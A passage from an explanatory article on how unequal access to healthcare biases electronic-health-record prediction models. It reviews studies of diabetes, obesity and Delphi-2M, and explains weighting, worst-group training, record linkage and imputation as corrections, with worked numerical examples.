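The researchers then built a model for 52,046 participants with no type 2 diabetes in their EHR. It used two years of EHR data to predict whether a diabetes diagnosis would appear in the next two years. The best version was a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.754. They set the threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The last two rows of this table are estimates based on the reported incidence in each group.

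| | Standard care | Cost-constrained care | Delayed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23,705 | 22,822 | 18,626 |
| Average age | 58.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| Sensitivity | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Reported 95% interval | 65.9–67.0% | 57.6–58.9% | 56.3–57.7% |
| Approximate number of new diabetes cases | 142 | 160 | 130 |
| 95% interval from that number of cases | 59–74% | 51–66% | 48–66% |

AUC did not differ significantly between the groups. The gap in sensitivity looks large and very certain, but the reported intervals are far too narrow. Only 0.6% of participants developed diabetes, which is about 312 people. Sensitivity is a share of those people, so its precision depends on how many of them there are. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

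p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of cases. For standard care, 142 cases give a margin of 7.8 percentage points. Using all 23,705 people as n gives 0.6 points, which matches the reported interval, and the same is true of the other two groups. Zink and colleagues describe their intervals only as derived from the central limit theorem, but they appear to have counted everyone in each group, including the 99% who didn't develop diabetes.

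When n is the number of cases, the gap between standard and cost-constrained care is 8.2 points, plus or minus about 11, and the gap between standard and delayed care is 9.4 points, plus or minus about 11.5. Both ranges include zero. The model may well miss more cases among people with poor access, but differences of this size could also easily arise by chance.

Age could explain part of the gap too. People with poor access were much younger on average, and a diabetes model tends to predict lower risk for younger people. With one threshold for everyone, the model flags fewer of them, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The study found this pattern, with specificity about two points higher in the groups with poor access. Comparing people of similar age would show how much of the gap remains.

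The outcome data are another weakness because they came from the same incomplete EHRs, so the true sensitivity in each group could be higher or lower than reported. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate the outcomes.

They also tried two changes to the model. Adding an indicator for standard care didn't change the AUC and raised sensitivity slightly in the delayed care group. Adding all the conditions participants had reported raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4%, or about 18 more of the 160 cases, and removed most of the gap between groups. The researchers tested both versions on the same people, so this improvement is probably more certain than the gap itself, although the increase in AUC wasn't significant.

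The study excluded people with diabetes in their EHR, but not people who said they had diabetes, and type 2 diabetes was one of the conditions in the survey. If the added inputs included that condition, some of the improvement may have come from learning which participants already had the disease. That would help a hospital find diagnoses missing from its records, but it wouldn't show that the model had become better at predicting new disease.

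These figures are from a 2024 preprint. *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2026) is a later version, published in Nature Health, and anyone who plans to rely on the figures should check them against it.

### A reversed gap in childhood obesity

Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, found that a model did slightly better for groups that often have worse access to care. They matched 4,777 children in the Philadelphia area who had become obese with 4,777 who had a healthy weight. They trained four types of model to distinguish the two groups using demographic data and patterns of earlier and current diagnoses.

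| Group | AUC across the four types of model |
|---|---|
| Enrolled in Medicaid or a related public programme | 0.79–0.80 |
| Not enrolled | 0.74–0.76 |
| Black | 0.78–0.79 |
| White | 0.74–0.76 |
| Race unknown | 0.72–0.73 |

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses most useful for prediction were more common among Black children and children with Medicaid. For example, an asthma diagnosis at the earlier visit was the most predictive input in three of the four types of model, and Black children were 25% of the sample but 49% of those with this diagnosis. The gap by insurance is probably real, since the Medicaid group had over 3,000 children and sampling error in the gap would be roughly 0.02.

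The study's outcome measure was better than most because the researchers calculated obesity from measured height and weight instead of relying on a doctor to enter a code. But they kept fewer than 10% of the original 49,694 pairs of children, mainly because both children in a pair needed measurements from two visits. The children with Medicaid in the study had insurance and a clinic that weighed them regularly, so we can't tell from their results how the model would perform for children who rarely see a doctor.

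The study also reports only AUCs. Half of the sample was obese by design, so the models' predicted risks would be wrong for an ordinary clinic. A hospital would have to recalibrate the models and then check calibration and sensitivity in each group.

### Other recent results

Several recent studies found little or no gap. *Development and validation of an interpretable longitudinal preeclampsia risk prediction* reports no significant difference in how well its model predicted pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, by race or between patients with public and private insurance. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* describes a model that predicts readmission after surgery for cancer of the womb lining. The model's AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.72 and its calibration slope between 0.94 and 0.99 across age groups,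 types of insurance and types of surgery.

These results are encouraging, but both models apply to people already receiving care, either in pregnancy or after an operation. Unequal access is less likely to affect their records than those of people who might have undiagnosed diabetes.

A model can also perform similarly across groups but poorly overall. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested a model that predicts missed primary care appointments on 92,457 patients, 43% of whom paid for their own care or used a charity care programme. Performance was mostly similar across racial and ethnic groups, but the overall AUC was 0.58, not much better than chance, and the calibration slope was 0.41.

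*CardioMeta* (2026), a model of diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease, had a larger calibration error among lower-income and older participants, but its AUC varied only from 0.829 to 0.847 across sex and age groups. Reporting only one of these measures would have given an incomplete picture, as in the made-up example of nurses' phone calls.

The gap also appears reversed in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, which tested a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without these events, so it greatly overestimated everyone's risk. The paper describes the model's calibration for admissions as slightly better for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients.

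That description is correct but could mislead. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, 13% of Black patients and 10% of White patients are admitted. The prediction is closer to the truth for Black patients, but they are at higher risk than White patients with the same score. A programme that selected patients by score would treat the two groups as equally ill. If the developers corrected the average overestimate without considering race, the model would underestimate risk for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same kind of error in the algorithm that predicted cost.

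### Recording patterns learned by Delphi-2M

A model trained on a large dataset can still learn who gets recorded. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Its design is similar to that of the language models behind chatbots, but it processes a sequence of diagnoses instead of words and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC was about 0.76 on participants held out of the training data.

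The diagnoses came from participants' own reports, GPs, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but some participants lacked data from some of these sources. Delphi-2M learned the resulting pattern of missing data. For diseases found only in hospital records, it predicted rates that were on average ten times higher if a person already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection that UK Biobank draws from hospital records in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. People who have been in hospital are often sicker, so some of this difference may be real, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it is an artefact of incomplete data.

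Testing on other UK Biobank participants tends to reward the model for predicting low risk when hospital records are missing. If a participant's records are missing, the model predicts a low rate of septicaemia, and the prediction counts as correct because no septicaemia appears in the data. In real use, someone who had avoided hospital because of cost or distance could get the same low prediction and then become seriously ill. The volunteers are also healthier than average, which is another reason to test the model on other people.

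The researchers also tested Delphi-2M on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later UK Biobank data. The small drop suggests that much of what the model learned is about disease. But the Danish diagnoses came mainly from a national hospital register, so the test couldn't show how well the model performs for people whose illnesses appear only in a GP's records.

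A more specific test is to delete everything from one source in full patient records and measure how much the predicted risks fall. The patients' health hasn't changed, so the whole fall comes from the missing data. An auditor could test the effect of access in a similar way, by deleting visits from records like Ruth's until they are as sparse as Dana's. The model's sensitivity on the shortened records would show how much it depends on frequent visits, although deleting visits at random wouldn't reproduce Dana's habit of coming only in an emergency.

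### Testing after deployment

A model that passes these tests can still fail later, because healthcare use changes. People who lose insurance make fewer visits, and many Americans may lose it after the Medicaid changes in January 2027. If a clinic moves half its check-ups to video, its staff will take fewer blood pressure readings. A model that treats a missing reading as normal will then predict lower risks for patients whose health hasn't changed. If a hospital starts to require a referral for heart ultrasounds, patients without a family doctor will probably get fewer of them.

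Outcomes arrive slowly. The developers of a two-year diabetes model have to wait two years to learn whether this month's predictions were right. In the meantime, they can track four figures for each access group:

1. The number of patients scored, compared with the size of the group in the target population.
2. The share of patients with each important input on file.
3. The average predicted risk.
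4. The share of patients flagged.

Suppose the average predicted risk for uninsured patients falls from 12% to 9% in three months, while their triage scores stay the same and fewer of them have a blood pressure reading on file. The most likely cause is a change in what gets recorded, and the developers can investigate before anyone is harmed. A fall in the number of uninsured patients scored would be just as concerning, since the model can't help people who have stopped coming in for care.

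A model that directs care changes the data later collected about its patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of admission for each of 100 patients, nurses phone everyone above 25%, and the calls prevent a third of admissions. Then 20 patients are admitted, so the model appears to overestimate risk by 10 percentage points. If the developers retrain it on this data, it will predict 20%, the nurses will stop phoning, and the admission rate will return to 30%.

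*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* studied a programme that used models to choose which Medicaid members should get extra support. The treatment group's acute care visits fell by an estimated 92 per 1,000 months of enrolment relative to a control group. A developer who later trained a model on those members' visits without knowing about the programme would underestimate how much care similar people need when they don't get such support.

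For diagnoses, the effect can be the opposite. Patients whom the model flags get more appointments and tests, so their records gain diagnoses and their predicted risks rise. Dana isn't flagged, has no ultrasound, and keeps her 0 for heart failure. Each round of retraining could widen the difference between the two women's predicted risks, even though they have the same disease. Pfohl and colleagues similarly caution that even accurate models can cause harm and worsen disparities when used.

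Developers should therefore store each prediction with the care that followed it. If they introduce the model at some clinics first, the others would provide a comparison group until they start using it too. If the nurses don't have time to phone everyone who qualifies, they could choose at random among patients near the threshold, which would show how similar patients fare with and without a call.

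### Reporting standards and US rules

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe anything they did to make the model fairer. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a set of questions for judging such studies, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. STANDING Together recommends that publishers of health datasets document whom each dataset includes, who is missing and any known biases, and that developers identify groups at risk of harm and test the model on them. All three leave researchers considerable freedom to choose the groups, so a study could follow them without testing the model by patients' access to care.

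A 2024 US federal rule required healthcare providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by decision tools. It covered race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not income or access to care. As federal requirements narrow, Runquist proposes tiered governance for small and safety-net health systems. These systems treat many of the patients with the worst access and may have few staff to run an audit, so they would benefit most if vendors had to supply results by access group as a condition of sale.

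## Correcting the sample by weighting

When a dataset has too few patients of some kind, developers can give more weight to the ones it has. In a simple example from *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression*, people with certain characteristics have a 25% chance of entering a dataset, so each one who enters gets a weight of 4 to make up for the three out of four who don't.

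### Importance weights

An importance weight compares how common a person's covariates are in the target population and in the dataset:

w(x) = P(X = x in the target population) / P(X = x in the dataset).

To train a model with these weights, developers multiply the model's error on each patient by that patient's weight and minimise the total. They can also weight the errors on test patients to estimate how the model would perform in the target population.

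The weights are valid under two conditions. The difference between the dataset and the target population must be a covariate shift, so weighting can't correct for unequal recording. Every kind of person in the target population must also have some chance of being in the dataset, a condition called overlap.

With dozens of covariates, most combinations are too rare to count. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) describes a way round this. The developers pool the dataset with a sample of the target population and train a classifier to estimate e(x), the probability that a person with covariates x comes from the target sample. By Bayes' rule,

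w(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x)) × size of dataset / size of target sample.

Yan reweighted claims in much the same way to estimate observability. The target sample doesn't need outcomes, so a household survey can serve as one if it defines the covariates as the dataset does and resembles the target population. *Weight a Minute* (2025) warns that weighting to an unrepresentative sample gives results for the people in that sample, not for the target population.

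### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose infrequent users of care make up 30% of the target population but only 100 of the 1,000 patients in a dataset. Their weight is 0.30 / 0.10, or 3, and everyone else's is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. A classifier trained to distinguish the target sample from the dataset would give the same weights. If the target sample also has 1,000 people, the pooled data contain 300 infrequent users from the target and 100 from the dataset. The probability e that an infrequent user comes from the target sample is therefore 0.75, and the odds e / (1 − e) equal the weight of 3.

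If the outcome happens to 20% of infrequent users and 10% of other people, the true rate in the target population is 13%. The unweighted dataset gives 11%, and the weighted one gives 13%.

The cost is precision, because a few people with large weights can dominate the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

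| | Infrequent users are 10% of the data | Infrequent users are 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of infrequent users | 100 | 10 |
| Weight of each infrequent user | 3 | 30 |
| Weight of everyone else | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Effective sample size | 692 | 105 |
| Change in the estimated outcome rate if one more infrequent user has the outcome | 0.3 points | 3 points |

Even an effective sample size of 692 may overstate how much the developers can learn about infrequent users, because it applies to estimates for the whole population. The sample still includes only 100 infrequent users.

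People with no chance of appearing in the sample can't be weighted, because the formula would divide by zero. This is easy to miss in practice, since the formula can still give a weight to the group they belong to. If a third of infrequent users never go to this hospital, for example, the formula still gives infrequent users a weight of 3. Those who do go then represent those who don't, on the untested assumption that their risks are the same.

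### Weights for inclusion and consent

Inverse probability weighting weights each included person by the inverse of their estimated chance of being included. When the dataset is a sample of the target population, these weights are the importance weights multiplied by a constant. Developers estimate the chance of inclusion with a model, usually a logistic regression, which should include every variable that affects both inclusion and the outcome.

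People often pass through several stages before they enter a dataset, and their chance of inclusion is the product of their chances of passing each stage. Someone with a 50% chance of visiting the hospital and an 80% chance of then consenting has a 40% chance of inclusion, and so a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. *Social determinants of recovery from ongoing symptoms following COVID-19* used this method with two British studies. The researchers separately modeled who answered a questionnaire and who entered the analysis, multiplied the two sets of weights, and capped the most extreme 5% at each end.

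Consent is hard to model because analysts may not be allowed to see the records of people who refused. They can still calculate simple weights by age and gender from England's opt-out counts. With the rates from the end of June 2021, each remaining person in their thirties would get a weight of 1.07 and each child under 10 a weight of 1.01. These weights restore the age mix but can't correct for differences in health.

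A biobank inside a health system has more data to use because it can compare participants with the system's other patients. Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this for ATLAS, a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*. Of the people staff invited, 64% agreed to join, but the researchers couldn't see who had been invited, so they had to model invitation and agreement together. The strongest predictor of participation was getting primary care from the university's health system, as 70% of participants did, compared with 22% of other patients. Participants also averaged 12.8 visits a year, compared with 6.7 for other patients.

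Sometimes no data exist on the people left out of the sample, so researchers can't estimate the weights. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* recommends repeating the analysis over a range of plausible weights and reporting how much the result changes.

### Weights for irregular visits

A dataset can include the right people and still capture them mostly when they are ill. Inverse-intensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to visits that were unlikely to happen. It needs a model of the visit rate, which Zhang, Heath and colleagues (2025), in *Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias*, write as

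visit rate at time t = λ₀(t) × exp(γ × Z(t)).

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that everyone shares, and Z(t) is information from the record that helps predict visits, such as the last blood pressure reading. Each visit gets a weight of 1 / exp(γ × Z(t)).

Suppose patients visit in 40% of the months that follow a high blood pressure reading and in 10% of the months that follow a normal one. Their systolic pressure averages 150 in the first group of months and 130 in the second, and the two groups are the same size, so the true average is 140. The average across visits is 146, because four-fifths of visits follow a high reading. Giving those visits a quarter of the weight of the others brings the average back to 140.

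Weighting works only if, among people with the same recorded history, whether they come in is unrelated to how ill they are at that moment. Poor access makes this assumption doubtful. *Intercept Estimation of Semi‐Parametric Joint Models* points out that feeling unwell can lead to more visits, or to fewer if the patient can't get to the clinic. Dana comes only when she can't breathe, and nothing in her record predicts when that will be. Joint models instead let an unrecorded trait of the patient affect both visits and health, but according to Zhang and colleagues, they can't handle visits that depend on a time-varying covariate.

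The visit model also has to include people who never came back. Zhang and colleagues prove that leaving them out biases the weights, because the visit rates then come only from people who returned. In their simulations, the bias grew as visits became rarer and follow-up shorter. In a trial of treatments for depression, dropping these patients made symptoms seem to improve faster than they did. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which 75% of long-term studies of older adults excluded people for lack of follow-up.

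Patients may also drop out because of how their illness is progressing. In *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout*, Stefan and Pullenayegum (2026) multiply the visit weight by the inverse of the chance that the patient is still under follow-up. In simulations where symptoms affected dropout, weighting for visits alone gave biased results at any sample size, while the combined weights removed the bias as the sample grew.

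Most uses of visit weights so far concern treatments or the course of a disease. *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder* (Kalia, Saarela and colleagues, 2023) applied them to diabetes drugs in primary care. *The effect of a Veterans Affairs rapid rehousing and homelessness prevention program* (2024) applied them to housing status, which staff recorded only when a veteran came in for care. If a training table has one row per visit, frequent visitors supply most of the rows, and a developer could use the same weights to correct for this.

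### Checking the weights

| Weights | Model needed | Data needed on people or times not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Classifier that separates the dataset from a target sample | Covariates of a sample of the target population |
| Inverse probability weights for inclusion or consent | Chance of inclusion at each stage | Covariates, or at least counts by group, for people left out |
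| Inverse-intensity weights | Visit rate over time | Follow-up periods of all patients, including those with no later visits |

A developer should start by calculating the weighted average of each covariate and comparing it with the average in the target population. The comparison should include some covariates that weren't used to create the weights, since agreement on the others is partly a result of the weighting itself.

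The next step is to check that the dataset and the target overlap. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, suggest comparing the distribution of estimated inclusion chances in each. A classifier that separates the two almost perfectly is a sign of too little overlap. Liu and colleagues also use the design effect, the actual sample size divided by the effective one, and suggest that a cautious analyst might want it to be well below 10. It is 1.4 in the example with 100 infrequent users and 9.5 in the one with 10.

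If a few weights are enormous, the developer can cap them, which makes the estimate more stable but more biased. Stefan and Pullenayegum measured this trade-off when estimating the total burden of symptoms over time, whose true value was about 163. In their hardest setting, with 200 patients and 80% dropout, the uncapped estimate was too low by 3.4 on average, with a standard error of 14. Capping the top 1% of weights increased the bias to 5.4 but cut the standard error to 5.7, so a typical estimate was much closer to the truth. They recommend calculating standard errors by resampling the data, because the usual formulas gave values that were too low in small samples.

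### Reweighted biobanks

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared 491,268 UK Biobank volunteers with census records of 687,491 people from the population that the biobank had invited. They modelled participation with ten traits that both sources recorded, such as education, home ownership and self-reported health, and all their pairwise combinations. Only 4.4% of volunteers reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census. After weighting, the figure was 8.5%.

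Weighting also reduced bias in associations between traits. Among volunteers, older people were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, the reverse of the pattern in the census. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no traits and 78% in associations between other traits. These figures are optimistic because the researchers had built the weights from the same traits. When they left both traits in an association out of the weights, the reduction was 69%. This figure better indicates how well the weights would work for a disease that the census doesn't cover, but it could still be too high because the remaining traits are closely related to the omitted ones.

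The effective sample size was about 200,000 based on the weights alone, and averaged 157,000 (32% of the original) across several regressions. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) extends the concern to genetic research.

In *To weight or not to weight?*, Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024) weighted three biobanks linked to EHRs. They took the UK Biobank weights from van Alten and colleagues, and used a national health survey to weight All of Us and the Michigan Genomics Initiative, which recruits mainly people having procedures under anaesthesia. For the typical diagnosis, weighting multiplied the prevalence by 0.82 in All of Us, 0.61 in Michigan and 1.06 in UK Biobank. It makes sense that prevalence fell in the American biobanks, which recruit many patients, and rose in UK Biobank, which recruits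 healthy volunteers.

The weighted figures may still be wrong. In All of Us, weighting mainly on social and demographic traits lowered the share of people with an anxiety diagnosis only from 32.0% to 30.5%, while the national survey gives 6.1%. Some of that gap comes from the definition of a diagnosis, which required only a single code at any time. In Michigan, weighting brought the White share close to the national one, but a developer who checked only that share would miss that the Asian share rose from 3.7% to 11.4%, well above the survey's 5.9%.

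Salvatore and colleagues also tested the known association between sex and colorectal cancer. In national data, women have lower odds of the disease than men, with an odds ratio of about 0.66 to 0.76.

| Biobank | Odds ratio, unweighted | Odds ratio, inverse probability weights |
|---|---|---|
| All of Us | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Michigan Genomics Initiative | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| UK Biobank | 0.68 | 0.67 |

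Weighting improved the result in the Michigan data, made it slightly worse in All of Us and barely changed it in UK Biobank. Salvatore and colleagues think the All of Us result reflects an association that differs between racial and ethnic groups, and they suggest analysing those groups separately. They say the realistic aim is to reduce bias rather than remove it.

The results from ATLAS are mixed too. Weights ranged from 0.07 to 25.3 and reduced the effective sample size from 48,664 to 11,320. Pimplaskar and colleagues tested 1,879 known links between genetic variants and diseases, and report that weighting replicated 54% more of them. That figure compares the links found only with weights (17.8%) with those found only without them (11.5%). Including the 20.7% found in both analyses, weighting raised the total from 32.2% to 38.5%, an improvement of about a fifth. It also increased the number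 of significant results in the wrong direction from 3 to 114. This may be partly because people of non-European ancestry had larger weights, while most of the known links came from studies of Europeans.

### Why prediction models often gain less

A prevalence depends on the mix of people in the population, but a prediction model's risk estimate for someone with particular covariates need not. In the example with 1,000 patients, a model that has visit frequency as an input predicts 20% for infrequent users and 10% for everyone else, with or without weights. A model with no inputs predicts 11% for everyone. Weighting raises this to 13%, which is right on average but still 7 points too low for infrequent users.

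Weighting is most likely to help a model that is too rigid to fit every kind of patient well, but *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) reports only a slight improvement in a simple simulation of this case. Weighting can also do harm when the sample is small. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that importance weights can be unstable in finite samples and averages models to address this.

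Selection causes more problems when it depends on symptoms or other information that the model doesn't use. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) suggests checking for this with a regression that predicts who is in the sample from the model's inputs and other signs of the disease. If the other signs still help predict who is in the sample after accounting for the model's inputs, the model's predicted risks may not hold for people outside it.

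Weights built only from the model's inputs can't correct this kind of selection. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows this in a simulation where doctors tested only some heart patients. Weights based on the model's inputs made no difference. Correcting the selection required weights that included the factor driving the testing, even though the predictive model never used it. Developers worried about access should therefore include insurance, distance and transport in the model that produces the weights, even if they leave them out of the clinical model.

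Such factors are often missing from the target data. To study this problem, Liu and colleagues took 255,612 All of Us participants as the target and simulated selection by traits such as income and insurance. They trained models on the selected people, then estimated the models' error in the full group. Weighting by the traits they treated as known underestimated the error by more than a small margin in 18% of tasks. Their own method, which assumes the worst about the unknown traits, did so in only 3% of tasks but usually overestimated the error. They deliberately chose tasks in which performance dropped a lot, so weighting may do better in ordinary use.

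Choosing a suitable model can be simpler than weighting the data. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), the model trained on the cohort most similar to the target population had the best calibration in that population.

### Training for the worst-off group

Unlike importance weighting, worst-group training doesn't require knowledge of the target population, only a list of groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that the method minimizes the model's largest average error in any group. During training, it repeatedly increases the weight of the groups that currently have the highest error. The groups can be demographic or, as in that paper, defined by which tests doctors ordered.

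Some outcomes are harder to predict than others, so the highest error doesn't always mean the worst service. The earlier model with no inputs is an example, if error is measured by the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

| Training method | Predicted risk for everyone |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11% |
| Importance weights | 13% |
| Worst-group | 20% |
| Worst-group, after subtracting the error that no model could avoid | 15% |

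Infrequent users have the higher error at any predicted risk between 10% and 20%, so worst-group training fits the model only to them and doubles the predicted risk for everyone else.

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest of these tests on health records. They used data from 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex, or age. They compared standard training on everyone with separate models for each group, equal sampling from each group, choosing the model that did best on its worst-performing group, and several versions of worst-group training, including one that adjusted for outcome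 rates.

Standard training was usually best overall and for every group, with a few exceptions. In predicting deaths at Stanford, equal sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.003, and separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. Worst-group training by age made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. The simpler alternatives typically did better than worst-group training and took less computing.

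This fits the theory, since the models were flexible and the datasets large. But the study had little power to detect gains in small groups. Stanford's data had 8,189 Black patients, of whom 2% died, so there would have been only about 40 deaths among Black patients in the quarter of the data held back for testing. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* acknowledges that benefits might appear with simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance. The study didn't group patients by access to care.

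Later work is more favourable to worst-group training, though in a different setting. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses it for lung scans, where one combination of sex and cancer type had only five training examples. The researchers found that on small datasets the method could put nearly all its weight on a single difficult group, so they added a penalty to keep the weights more even. A model can also memorise a group of only five examples.

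Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving predictions for a group may require more patients from it or more informative inputs. In the example with 10 infrequent users, if the hospital recruited another 90, the effective sample size would rise from 105 to about 717.

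## Correcting the covariates and choosing the model's inputs

Weighting changes how much each record counts, but not what it contains. If Dana's row gets a weight of 3, it counts three times but still omits her heart failure. To correct the row, developers need new information about her from other organisations' records, from Dana herself or from a new measurement. Imputation and a better choice of inputs add no facts about any patient, so it makes sense to look for new information before relying on either.

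### Linking records from elsewhere

Claims list diagnoses from every provider that billed the insurer, so they help most with insured patients who see multiple providers. In the Florida data, adding claims changed illness scores most for patients with the lowest data continuity. Claims don't help with uninsured people or undiagnosed diseases.

Linking records with other hospitals and clinics can cover uninsured patients too. Cross and colleagues recommend common data standards and probabilistic linkage, in which software uses details such as name and date of birth to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. People who move often, or whose names appear with different spellings, are probably harder to match. A patient whose records aren't matched looks the same in the data as one who had no care elsewhere, so developers should report the share of patients matched in each group.

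The linked data also have to be available in the clinic when the model is used. Suppose developers link enough records to find every case in the earlier hypertension example. Their model will learn that patients without a diagnosis have a 5% risk. In a clinic that has only its own EHR, the model will then predict a 5% risk for everyone in group B without a record of hypertension, although their true rate is 9.3%. Developers who can link data only for research should use the linked data to measure what is missing and to check outcomes, but should train the model on the inputs the clinic will have.

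### Asking patients

Patients can report diagnoses made elsewhere, whether or not they have insurance. They can also describe symptoms, family history and trouble getting to appointments, which are often missing from an EHR. In the All of Us diabetes study, adding self-reported conditions raised sensitivity among people who had trouble affording care.

People can't report an undiagnosed disease, though. Dana could say that she gets breathless on the stairs, but not that she has heart failure. Cross and colleagues add that some groups have less digital health literacy or are less able to report on their own health. An app-only questionnaire could therefore miss many of the people with the poorest records, so a hospital should also offer it on paper and by telephone.

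Adding good survey answers from patients to a model's inputs may not be enough to make it fair. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* examined ways to identify emergency patients who need help with social problems that affect health. Even the models that used patients' answers to screening questions under-identified members of some racial and ethnic groups. Developers should therefore recheck the model's sensitivity for each group after adding the answers.

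### Measuring at the point of use

Only a new measurement can find undiagnosed disease. Suppose the clinic takes a blood pressure reading from everyone without a record of hypertension, and the reading is right for 90% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. Among people with a normal reading, the outcome rates are 5.2% in group A and 5.6% in group B, so the gap falls from 2.5 percentage points to 0.4. Among people with a high reading, the rates still differ, at 13.2% in group A and 16.7% in group B, because a larger share of group A's high readings are false positives. A second reading would reduce this gap. Electrocardiograms could also help, since models that used them transferred better between high and low users of care than models that used diagnosis codes.

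Staff need to take the measurement the same way for every patient. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* warns that once doctors know which inputs a model uses, they may measure them differently in patients they suspect of having the disease. The same value would then mean different things in different patients.

Developers also need training data that include the new measurement, which can take years to collect if the outcome is slow to appear. People who never reach the clinic are still not measured.

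### Imputation when groups have different gaps

Imputation fills a blank with an estimate based on other data. *Developing clinical prediction models* reports that the usual recommendation is multiple imputation, which fills each blank several times to reflect uncertainty about the missing value. But imputation software fills only blanks, and Dana's record has a 0 for heart failure. Developers would first have to change such zeros to blanks for untested patients.

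Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, studied what happens when the reasons for missing values differ between groups. They simulated 100,000 people in a majority group and 1,000 in a marginalised group. Two-thirds of each group had a disease, which changed one covariate in the majority and a different one in the marginalised group. The researchers then deleted some values of the covariate that identified disease in the marginalised group, in three ways:

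- **Limited access:** they deleted half of the marginalised group's values and none of the majority's.
- **Guidelines designed for other patients:** they deleted half of the values among people whose other covariate was high, who were mostly majority patients with the disease.
- **Confirmation bias:** they deleted half of the values above a cut-off, to imitate doctors who test only when they expect a certain result.

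They filled in missing values with the overall mean, the mean of the person's group, or multiple imputation by regression on the other covariates, with or without group membership as a predictor. The table gives the average AUC in the marginalised group over 100 simulations.

| Reason for gaps | Overall mean | Group mean | Regression | Regression with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | 0.679 | 0.872 | 0.651 | 0.795 |
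| Guidelines designed for other patients | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.815 | 0.804 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.641 | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.630 |

With limited access, the AUC for the whole population was between 0.995 and 0.996 with every method, although the AUC in the marginalised group varied by 0.22 between methods. The whole-population AUC alone therefore gave no reason to prefer one method. The simulation was an extreme case, because the gaps affected the only covariate that revealed disease in a group that made up 1% of the population. In further simulations with less extreme differences between the groups, there was still no method that was always best.

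It seems obvious that a group's own mean should be a better estimate than everyone's, but Jeanselme and colleagues show that it can be worse. If every blank in a group gets the same value,

average squared error = (average missing value − value filled in)² + variance of the missing values.

Suppose doctors measure blood pressure in group B only when a patient looks ill. The recorded readings average 150 in group B and 138 in the whole dataset, but group B's missing readings would have averaged 132. Filling the gaps with the group mean would then give values that are 18 points too high on average, while the overall mean would give values that are 6 points too high. If the missing readings would have averaged 150, the group mean would be the better choice. The dataset is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which method to use.

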